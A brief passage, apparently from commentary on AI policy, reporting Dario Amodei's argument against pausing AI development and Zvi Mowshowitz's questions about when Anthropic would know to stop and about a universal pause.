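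Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he thinks the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded otherwise. Mowshowitz asks how the company would know it had reached that point, and whether Amodei would still oppose an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it.
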